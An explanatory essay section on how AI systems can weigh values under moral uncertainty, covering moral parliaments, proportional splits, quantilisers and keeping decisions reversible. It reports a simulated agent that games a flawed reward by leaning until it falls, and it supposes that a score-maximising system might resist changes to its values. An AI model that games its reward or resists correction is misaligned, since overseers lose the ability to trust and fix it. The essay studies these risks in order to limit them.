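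Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose an "automated parliament" in which AI delegates would write answers, amend one another's and score the results. They tested only the scoring. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers to moral questions, along with human scores for how well each answer fitted deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The models then scored 20 new answers under each theory. For comparison, the same models also scored the answers without examples, giving each answer a single score that counted for all three theories.

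The researchers measured error as the sum of squared differences from the human scores, which they call the loss. It fell by 35.2% for Claude, 72.3% for Bard and 64.3% for ChatGPT, an average of 57.3%. This is weak evidence for parliaments because the experiment changed two things at once, giving the parliament version 40 examples as well as separate scores. We can calculate from the published human scores that the best possible single scores would have had a loss of about 2.8, lower than the parliament versions' 2.98 to 3.78. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the examples.

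Majority preferences in a moral parliament can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of the delegates prefer a clinic, then a school, then legal aid. Another third prefer the school, then legal aid, then the clinic, and the rest prefer legal aid, then the clinic, then the school. Two-thirds would choose the clinic over the school, two-thirds the school over legal aid, and two-thirds legal aid over the clinic. A system that put these choices to the parliament one at a time could keep switching among the three and pay for each switch. Newberry and Ord note that deciding everything at once would solve the problem but would be too complicated in practice.

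*There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (2023) argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined under minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, and that every method of deciding under moral uncertainty must sometimes give pathological results. If that is right, even a better voting rule would give some of these results, and an owner could only choose which ones to accept.

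A simpler compromise is to divide the money in proportion to one's confidence in each view. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant say in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in something like this way. In the schooling example, the owner is 75% confident that B is better, so B would get 75% of the budget and A 25%. If results are proportional to funding, this split reduces the worst possible loss from 25 QALYs to 18.75, but it also reduces the expected value from 325 QALYs to 318.75.

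### Limiting optimisation

A very wide search can turn up a rare option with a badly mistaken score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's remedy, the quantiliser. It starts from a set of ordinary actions, each weighted by how likely a person would be to take it. It then ranks them by score and picks at random from, say, the top 10% instead of taking the highest.

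A quantiliser that uses the top 10% of actions is at most ten times as likely as a person to take any given action. This limits how often it can make an unusual mistake, and keeps its expected harm to at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. For a quantiliser that uses the top 1%, both limits rise to a hundred times.

Suppose that human planners might propose any of a vast number of programmes, which are worth 100 QALYs on average with a standard deviation of 10. The system scores them correctly, except that one in a thousand does 1,000 QALYs of harm to an omitted good and gets a higher score than all the rest. The results are:

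| How the system chooses | Average value of a harmless choice | Chance of a harmful choice | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 0.1% | 99 |
| At random from the top 10% | 118 | 1% | 106 |
| At random from the top 1% | 127 | 10% | 14 |
| Highest score | none chosen | 100% | −1,000 |

Choosing from the top 10% works best of these four, but the owner could tell this only by knowing roughly how common and how harmful the bad programmes are. If no programmes were harmful, the best of a million would be worth about 149 QALYs, and choosing from the top 10% would give up about a fifth of that.

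Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a system meant to hop forward was rewarded for leaning forward, and the version trained to maximise that reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers based on human demonstrations did better than the maximising systems in all three tasks, but imitating the demonstrations did slightly better than quantilising in two of them. Carey also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how much good the score can miss, and that without such a limit, imitation has the best guarantee.

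Quantilisers give less protection when decisions are repeated, since a system with a 1% chance of making a harmful choice in each decision has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 independent decisions. They also do little about an ordinary weight error. If a system undervalues schooling, health programmes will fill the top 10% of its list as well as the first place. As *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, optimising less strongly doesn't repair an unreliable measure of value.

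Cross and colleagues, who gave the example of the railway switches, also recommend quantilisers, partly because they may be easier to correct. A system that maximises its score might resist a change to its values because the change would lower its expected score.

### Keeping choices open

An error does less harm if people can reverse the decision. Suppose the owner of the schooling system has to fund A or B every year for ten years and will learn the correct weight after the first year. With a ten-year contract for B, the expected loss is 31 QALYs. With a one-year contract, the owner can switch to A if the weight turns out to be below 0.20, which lowers the expected loss to 3.1 QALYs. The shorter contract therefore saves about 28 QALYs in expectation, before subtracting the cost of switching.

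An AI can learn by acting if people can respond. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this by having an assistant compare asking a question with acting and waiting for the user to correct it. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that correction can help a lot. On 22 of their tasks, 33% of one agent's initial plans were impossible to carry out. After people rejected some plans and the agent revised them, that fell to 8%. The bad plans harmed no one because they were only proposals.

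A moral weight is harder to correct by looking at results than a plan is. If a system funds too few schools, enrolment figures will show how many children went without schooling, but not how much their schooling should have counted. Someone has to compare the results with a stated aim, which is how the US transplant network found the error in its lung score.

Some weights also change over time. Under the British government's discount rates, the amount of money equivalent to one QALY grows by about 2% a year. If a system never updated its exchange rate, the rate would be wrong by a factor of 1.5 after 20 years, and the factor rule would guarantee only 67% of the best value. Updating the rate every five years would keep the error within a factor of about 1.1 and the guarantee above 90%.

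Frequent revisions can also do harm. If a weight moves back and forth across a switching value, a system that follows it will keep opening and closing the same programmes. The owner can avoid this by revising weights on a fixed schedule, as NICE does when it applies its 2026 value set only to new evaluations, and moving money only when the expected gain exceeds the cost of the move.

Reversibility also affects when a system should ask a person to decide. It could reasonably fund a one-year tutoring programme on its own, even with some doubt about the value of schooling. It should refer a proposal to close a school to a person, because by the time anyone corrects the weight on schooling, the teachers will have found other jobs and the children will be too old to return.
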